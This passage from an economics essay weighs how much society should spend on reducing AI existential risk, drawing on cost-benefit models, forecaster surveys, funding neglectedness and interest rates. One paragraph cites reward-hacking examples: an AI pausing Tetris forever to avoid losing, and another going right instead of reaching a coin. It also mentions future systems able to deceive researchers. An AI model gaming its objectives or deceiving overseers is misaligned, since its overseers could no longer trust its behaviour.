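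In another 33 per cent of the draws the best budget was zero. Spending is not worthwhile in the model if the risk is very small or money hardly reduces it. For example, a risk of 0.1 per cent justifies no spending if everything else stays at the baseline. In almost all the draws, the best budget was either zero or an enormous programme of at least 1 per cent of GDP.

### A problem with the arithmetic

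Jones's budgets look too large even on his own assumptions. In his baseline case, people spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 each in total, to reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. Jones also estimates that people would pay at most 60 per cent of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk, yet in his baseline they spend more than one and a half years' GDP to eliminate two thirds of it.

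The discrepancy seems to arise because the model reduces the risk through ten years of spending but subtracts the lost consumption as if it lasted one year. Counting the loss in all ten years reduces the best baseline budget to zero. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending is then worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 per cent, though at a risk of 5 per cent the best budget is still about 8 per cent of GDP. The share of random draws that justify any spending falls from 67 per cent to roughly 15 per cent.

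The correction doesn't show that AI safety is a bad buy, because Jones's baseline assumes, very pessimistically, that the first dollars would do little. In a 2025 talk, Jones said that spending $100 billion, about a third of 1 per cent of GDP, was easy to justify. Under his formula, that sum would remove about one part in 900 of the risk, but it would have to remove one part in 340 to be worth its cost at $10 million a life. The formula leaves out cheap early opportunities, such as hiring the first few thousand researchers, whereas real programmes usually do the most useful work first. But nobody has measured how much of the risk the first $100 billion would remove.

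The interaction between large projects that Martin and Pindyck describe would also matter at the budgets Jones considers, but hardly at all for a programme of a few billion dollars.

### Is Covid a fair comparison?

Jones also argues, without relying on the model, that Covid threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of Americans, and that the country gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response, mostly by working, shopping and travelling less. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. Yet the donors in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave the equivalent of about 0.002 per cent of American GDP to AI safety in 2025.

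If people were equally worried about both dangers and could do as much about each, these choices would imply very different values for a life. Anyone defending existing budgets has to argue either that Americans think AI is much less dangerous than Jones's experts do, or that money would do much less to reduce the danger from AI, and either could be true.

Even the Covid figure implies a lower value of life than Jones uses. Four per cent of GDP is about $3,400 a person at today's incomes. If giving it up lowered the average person's risk of death by 0.3 percentage points, people paid about $1.1 million for each life saved. If it lowered the risk by 0.1 points, they paid $3.4 million.

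In a similar calculation, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) estimates in *Existential AI risk* that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million for each American life, a tenth of the value she takes from Jones for comparison. Yet 60 per cent of adults in a 2023 survey called asteroid monitoring a top priority for NASA. Her estimate depends on a guess that NASA has permanently halved the risk. She suggests that people may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or may be unable to judge very small probabilities.

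An emergency differs from prevention in several ways. People who stayed at home during Covid protected themselves first, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens before anyone else, but Chevalier points out that much of the benefit of making AI safer would go to other countries. People also knew that avoiding crowds would reduce their risk. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, adds that the deaths and costs of Covid were well defined, while it isn't clear what a large investment in AI safety would consist of.

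The 4 per cent also combined the effects of private caution, government orders and disrupted trade, so nobody chose it as a budget, and it didn't last ten years. Jones acknowledges that the episode was short and that nobody knows whether the sacrifice was the right size.

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, suggests climate change as a closer parallel, since it also involves paying for years to avoid a future danger. He puts American spending on it at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP. So a country can sustain spending on the scale of Jones's 1 per cent, but climate spending also buys power stations and cars that people would need anyway.

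The Covid comparison therefore doesn't show how much to spend on AI. It is a bigger problem for the view that every existing choice is a reasonable judgment. The same country that had been unwilling to spend a few billion dollars a year preparing for a pandemic sacrificed trillions once one began. Unlike the contrast with AI, this contrast involves a single danger, and people could have looked up roughly how often it occurs.

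### Where the probabilities come from

Jones bases his claim that experts take the risk seriously mainly on a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how 1,321 researchers answered the survey question closest to his. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The question set no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive, so 5 per cent is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years.

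Lashkari lists several reasons to distrust such answers. People tend to pull extreme probabilities towards the middle, judge by vivid examples, be overconfident and change their answers with the wording of the question. He also quotes critics who think the survey's organisers wrote it from the point of view of people already worried about extinction.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked the same question of 241 AI models, and 90 per cent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Their agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from much of the same writing.

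The best comparison between types of forecaster comes from a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 people, including experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Longterm Wiki's page *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the median estimates of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 as 3 per cent for the experts and 0.38 per cent for the superforecasters. The two groups were paid to debate for months, but their estimates barely moved closer together.

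Neither the superforecasters nor the experts have clearly earned more trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they did about equally well on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. But the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to advances in AI that later happened, compared with 24.6 per cent for the experts. This is a reason to prefer the experts' views on how fast AI improves, but a weaker reason to prefer their views on whether a very capable AI would kill people. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, questions resolving by 2030 should help show whether people who are good at medium-term prediction view long-term risks differently.

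Forecasters have recently become more worried about large accidents and attacks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which both experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Such an event could be far smaller than one that kills billions, so the survey doesn't settle the disagreement about extinction. But it suggests that AI safety spending, like pandemic spending, could be worthwhile partly because of the smaller disasters it prevents.

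Someone unsure whom to trust should weight each estimate by their confidence in it, rather than use the lowest. A person who is 90 per cent confident in the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 per cent and 10 per cent confident in the experts' figure should act on a risk of about 0.64 per cent by 2100, well above the superforecasters' figure alone.

### Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks even the superforecasters' numbers deserve little weight. In *David Thorstad*, a podcast episode by Pierson and Gibert, he points out that species usually last millions of years and that the known causes of extinction rarely wipe one out. The only mammal he can name that a pandemic drove extinct is a rat that lived on a single island. Ord puts the total existential risk over a century at 1 in 6, and Thorstad would put it a couple of orders of magnitude lower.

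Thorstad also argues that people respond wrongly to evidence. Researchers have looked closely at asteroids, volcanoes and climate change and found extinction from them very unlikely. Believers in high risk have then moved their concern to AI and engineered germs, where there is less evidence to examine. He calls this "regression to the inscrutable", and thinks the earlier findings should lower our estimates of the risk from AI and engineered germs too.

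That last step needs more support than Thorstad gives it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that one of ten boxes contains a bomb, and you open nine and find them empty. The chance that there is a bomb anywhere falls from 50 to 9 per cent, but the chance that it is in the tenth box rises from 5 to 9 per cent. Similarly, ruling out asteroids is a good reason to lower an estimate of the total risk, but not of the risk from AI. To justify lowering the AI estimate, he has to show that the people who warn about AI are unreliable, and he cites earlier warnings from some of them that tiny self-copying machines would destroy humanity. His interviewers answer that the same movement worried about pandemics before Covid. He replies that it had warned about pandemics that could end civilisation, and that Covid was not one of them.

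His objection to averaging is sounder. If the true risk is tiny and the guesses are mostly noise, a few high guesses will pull the average up, as Wittman suspected had happened with guesses about foreign aid. If nine people say zero and one says 20 per cent, the average is 2 per cent. The tournament's estimates for AI ranged from one in a million or less to 37 per cent, even without the most extreme tenth. Using medians reduces this problem but doesn't make uninformed guesses informative. Thorstad also notes that nobody has shown that skill at forecasting one or two years ahead carries over to forecasting a century ahead.

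### What another billion dollars has to achieve

These disagreements matter less for small increases in spending than for large ones. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation, spending $1 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 1 in 646,000. The table applies this threshold to AI, spreading each estimate evenly over the decades.

| Estimate of the risk from AI | Risk in a decade | Share of it that $1 billion must remove |
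|---|---|---|
| Ord, 10% in a century | 1.05% | 1 part in 6,800 |
| Experts, 3% by 2100 | 0.39% | 1 part in 2,500 |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.049% | 1 part in 320 |
| A hundredth of Ord's estimate | 0.01% | 1 part in 65 |

Under the superforecasters' estimate, an extra $1 billion would be worth spending if it removed about a three-hundredth of the risk they expect over a decade. That sum is almost twice what the bulletin's donors gave in 2025, and if spent competently it would very likely achieve that reduction. But a single year of spending at 1 per cent of GDP, about $310 billion, would have to remove nearly all of that risk to be worthwhile. Their estimate supports a budget of billions, while a budget of hundreds of billions would require a much higher probability of catastrophe or strong evidence that the money would reduce the risk.

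Thorstad's low estimate makes it harder for more spending to pass a cost-benefit test, but it could still pass. His more damaging claim is that some of the work does harm. He thinks lobbying about extinction has provoked a backlash against AI regulation in general, which has delayed rules on fraud, deepfakes and autonomous weapons. Lashkari objects that Jones treats spending on safety as separate from the pace of AI development, when most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast companies build it. Some safety research may even speed up development by helping companies build more capable systems.

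People who fund pandemic preparations can test them along the way by measuring how quickly a network detects an ordinary outbreak, or how many weeks a factory needs to produce a new vaccine. AI researchers also have small-scale evidence. Shulman and Thornley describe a system that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another that learned to go to the right-hand side of a game when its designers wanted it to reach a coin. Researchers can check whether a new training method prevents such behaviour, but they can't yet show that it would also work on a system capable of deceiving them.

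If a programme makes matters worse, a higher probability of disaster strengthens the case against it. The case for spending more on AI safety therefore depends on which programmes the money would fund. Until there is evidence of what works, a funder has more reason to pay for tests than to commit 1 per cent of GDP.

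## How much others' spending should change one's own estimate

A donor may calculate that another billion dollars for AI safety would be well spent, even though hardly anyone else is offering the money. On the weak version of the efficiency argument, other people's reluctance is some evidence that the calculation is wrong. How much it should count depends on what those people know and want.

### Why Karnofsky raised his estimate

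Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and wrote its 2013 post on broad market efficiency, initially believed that donors pay for good stories rather than good ideas. If he was right, causes with strong arguments and little emotional appeal should have had almost no funders. GiveWell's best guess at such a cause was research into how to make research more reliable, and in 2012 it couldn't identify any major foundation working on this. When it looked harder, it found several interested funders, and others who paid for such projects as part of their work in a particular field.

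Asteroid detection was already well funded, and expected deaths from impacts had become fairly low, although people had also told GiveWell that far-fetched catastrophes would be neglected. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had closed its biosecurity programme after government funding for strictly biodefence work rose from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion in 2010. Sloan partly credited its own programme for the increase, but Karnofsky wasn't convinced. Either way, an impression formed in 2000 that biodefence was neglected would have been badly out of date by 2010.

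Nobody had surveyed the whole of philanthropy to find these gaps. Karnofsky's explanation was that many people in foundations want to do good, take pride in their work and are drawn to problems that others ignore. Together they find many of the best opportunities, even if none of them compares all the causes.

He still thought some causes were extremely underfunded, because people give a great deal of money with little thought and hardly anyone compares causes before choosing one. Even if other donors have already taken the best $10 million of opportunities in an important field, the next $10 million there may do far more good than the same sum in a field that somebody chose carelessly. Brian Tomasik commented on the post that somebody works on almost everything, so the presence of a few funders doesn't show that a cause has enough money.

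Tomasik added that charity has no common unit of good, so a donor with unusual values should expect to find bargains that others have passed over. Karnofsky agreed, but thought finding one should also make the donor a little less sure of those values, since introspection is unreliable.

### A model of what low funding means

A simple model shows how much a donor should infer from other people's spending. Suppose that

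good done by a cause = (p + u) × ln(funding)

where p is the importance and tractability that you can see and u is the part you can't see, which may be positive or negative and is zero on average. The logarithm, ln, means that each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good. The good done by the next dollar is then

(p + u) ÷ funding.

Causes A and B look equally promising to you, with p equal to 11 for both, but other people give $100 million to A and $10 million to B. The table shows what you should expect from another $1 million, depending on how those people decided.

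| How others chose | Likely p + u for A | Likely p + u for B | Good done by next $1 million in A | Good done by next $1 million in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11 | 11 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| Equal chance of either | 15.5 | 6.5 | 0.155 | 0.65 |
| With full information and your values | 20 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If others chose at random, their spending contains no information about u, and B is ten times as good a use of your money. If they were fully informed and shared your goals, they would have moved money between A and B until another million did equal good in either. A must then be ten times as promising as B, for reasons you can't see, and B's small budget is no reason to prefer it. If you think these two possibilities are equally likely, B is still about four times as good.

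A cause with no funding needs a slightly different formula, because the previous one makes the first dollar infinitely valuable. Suppose the next million does (p + u) ÷ (funding + 10) units of good, with funding in millions. If donors chose at random, the first million given to an unfunded cause with an estimated p + u of 11 should do 1.1 units of good. But if well-informed donors who share your values can get 0.20 units per million elsewhere and still give the cause nothing, their neglect is a bad sign, because the true value of p + u must be 2 or less.

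The logarithm is an assumption. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on how the careers charity 80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems, objects that returns diminish at different rates in different fields. If the good done grew with the square root of funding, B would be only about three times as good as A in the random case. For some problems, such as eliminating a disease, nearly all the benefit comes when the work is finished, and the essay argues that diminishing returns hardly matter there. It also criticises 80,000 Hours for listing the $8 billion a year that the American government spent on climate change as an argument against working on it.

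A funding total may also represent fewer separate judgments than it seems. Most of the money donors gave to AI safety in 2025 came from Coefficient Giving, so the total largely reflects one institution's opinion. Karnofsky noted that one or two unusual funders can turn an underfunded cause into an overfunded one.

### Neglect with a known cause

A donor should therefore look for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good the money would do. Suppose other funders know everything about causes A and B, but half of B's benefits go to foreigners, whom you value and they ignore. They will stop funding B when another dollar spent on it does twice as much good, by your values, as another dollar spent on A. This is true however quickly returns diminish.

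In the example, B gets a tenth as much money as A, but you should expect B to be only twice as good as A. The funders' indifference to foreigners explains only part of the funding gap, and the rest suggests that they know something unfavourable about B. A critic of existing budgets therefore needs to say that a distortion exists and how large it is.

Governments may spend too little on preventing catastrophes because voters rarely learn who paid for prevention, much of the benefit goes to foreigners and future people, and disasters that have never happened are hard to imagine. These reasons apply less to the many AI safety donors who deliberately look for neglected problems and care about future people. If such donors have studied a project and turned it down, a like-minded donor should take that seriously. A legislature's lack of funding for the project doesn't reflect a judgment about it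 if the legislature has never discussed it.

One objection is that anyone can invent a reason of this kind. Voters are always short-sighted and officials always have their own interests, so a critic can blame them for the neglect of any favourite cause. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warns of this danger in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), his book about when to trust society's judgment over one's own. In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, he writes that sloppy critics will detect failure "every time you go looking for it, whether or not it's there".

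His example is babies in American hospitals who died of liver damage when a safer feeding product, Omegaven, was available abroad. Some parents drove for hours every month to buy Omegaven from a hospital in Boston. This contradicts the cynical theory that parents don't really care about newborns, which predicts that few would make such extraordinary efforts to save them.

Explanations for why some catastrophic risks are neglected can also be tested by their predictions. If donors ignored anything far-fetched, nobody would pay to find asteroids, but people do. The theory that voters would reward prevention if they knew about it fits the evidence better, since respondents in Gilens and colleagues' survey favoured governors who spent more on it. An explanation is also weak if it applies equally to well-funded causes.

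### Why a visible mistake can last

Yudkowsky distinguishes three properties that people tend to confuse when they call a system efficient. A price is efficient if you can't predict which way it will move without knowing something that other traders don't. A system is inexploitable if you can't gain from its mistakes, even when you can see them. For example, you may be sure that houses in a city are overpriced but have no practical way to bet against them. A system is adequate if it produces the good results its resources allow, so that no cheap, well-known way of saving thousands of lives goes unused.

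Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) illustrates the first idea with a $20 bill on the floor of Grand Central Station. If the bill has been there for a week, something must be wrong with it, because any of the thousands of people who pass every day would have picked up a real one. But if whoever picked it up had to fill in forms for a month and then give the money to strangers, a real bill might lie there for years.

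Mistakes in public budgets are harder to correct than mistakes in share prices. A trader who thinks a $40 share is worth $50 can buy it without persuading anybody, and if enough traders agree, their purchases push the price up. An economist who finds that $40 million of disease surveillance would prevent $50 million of losses can't buy the government's budget and keep the difference. The economist has to persuade legislators, who may gain nothing by agreeing. A budget can therefore be inadequate even though nobody can profit by correcting it, so the fact that a budget has lasted is much weaker evidence that it is right than it would be for a share price.

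*Inadequacy and Modesty*, another chapter of the book, uses the Bank of Japan as its example. Yudkowsky believed the bank's policy was costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth, even though prominent economists had explained the error in print. Those economists could not take over the bank, and its officials had little to gain personally from changing course.

He sided with economists such as Scott Sumner rather than claiming to have worked out a better policy himself, and argued that choosing the right expert in an existing dispute takes far less work than making an original discovery. A critic of catastrophe budgets therefore doesn't have to claim to know more about vaccines or AI than everyone in government. Choosing the right expert still isn't easy, though. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction by AI differed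 about eightfold after months of debate.

### Evidence from interest rates

If financial markets use information better than legislatures do, their prices might show whether investors expect an AI catastrophe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, look for the answer in real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. The standard formula is

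real interest rate = ρ + σ × growth

where ρ measures how much people discount the future, including their chance of dying, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should make lenders scarce and push rates up. If everyone thought there was a 50 per cent chance of extinction within a year, for example, a lender would want $20 back for every $10.

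In an earlier version of the argument, Chow and colleagues assumed about a 45 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2043, meaning AI that either speeds growth to 30 per cent a year or kills everyone. With that assumption, their model predicts a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent without such AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 per cent, so they concluded that investors did not expect either outcome soon.

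That conclusion concerns when powerful AI will arrive much more than whether it will be deadly. Raising the assumed chance that such AI would cause extinction from zero to 100 per cent increased the predicted interest rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent. The catastrophe estimates that matter for budgets are also too small to detect in interest rates. Toby Ord's estimate of 10 per cent in a century is roughly 0.1 per cent a year, which would add about 0.1 percentage points to rates. The 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points in 2022, probably because of inflation, war and tighter monetary policy.

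In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, updated 2026), Andrews and Farboodi examined how bond yields changed around 30 releases of new AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

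In standard theory, yields fall when investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome is less likely, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. If the second explanation accounts for the entire fall, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, and all 30 together lowered it by 2.9 points. Their initial estimate must then have been at least 2.9% a year, or about one in four over a decade. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these estimates may seem surprisingly large and that the assumptions behind them are implausible.

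They also compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in extinction risk alone should change both prices by the same proportion. The ratio between the prices moved, which means something else was changing too.

There are several other explanations for the fall in yields:

- The gains from AI may go mainly to people who own shares, while the people who buy bonds expect to earn less and so save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) carries the summary of a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent and the safe interest rate still falls to near zero.
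- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026). However, Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against an American default.
- Investors may fear a disaster that most people would survive. This usually lowers rates, because people save more to protect themselves, whereas fear of extinction should raise them.

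Share prices are also hard to interpret. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents wrote largely from Chen's outline, suggests that people may buy AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI, so high prices could reflect fear as well as optimism. But in the paper's model, a greater risk of extinction makes AI shares less attractive, because the insurance pays nothing if everyone dies.

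The same problem weakens any attempt to infer the chance of extinction from market prices. Traders who think a company will fail can bet against its shares and collect when it does. Traders who expect extinction can bet that interest rates will rise, but they profit only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. If the catastrophe comes without warning, prices never correct, and the traders who expected it make no profit.

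Chow and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that people who expect a catastrophe could borrow now and spend the money, including on AI safety, and would benefit even if the market never agreed with them. At realistic probabilities, though, the benefit is small. Suppose you borrow $100,000 for ten years at a real rate of 2 per cent and think there is a 1 per cent chance that humanity will be extinct before the debt is due. You would owe about $122,000, so the chance of never repaying is worth about $1,200 to you, and there is a 99 per cent chance that you would have to repay in full. Few people would take out a large loan for that, even though a 1 per cent risk of extinction in a decade could justify billions of dollars of public spending to reduce it.
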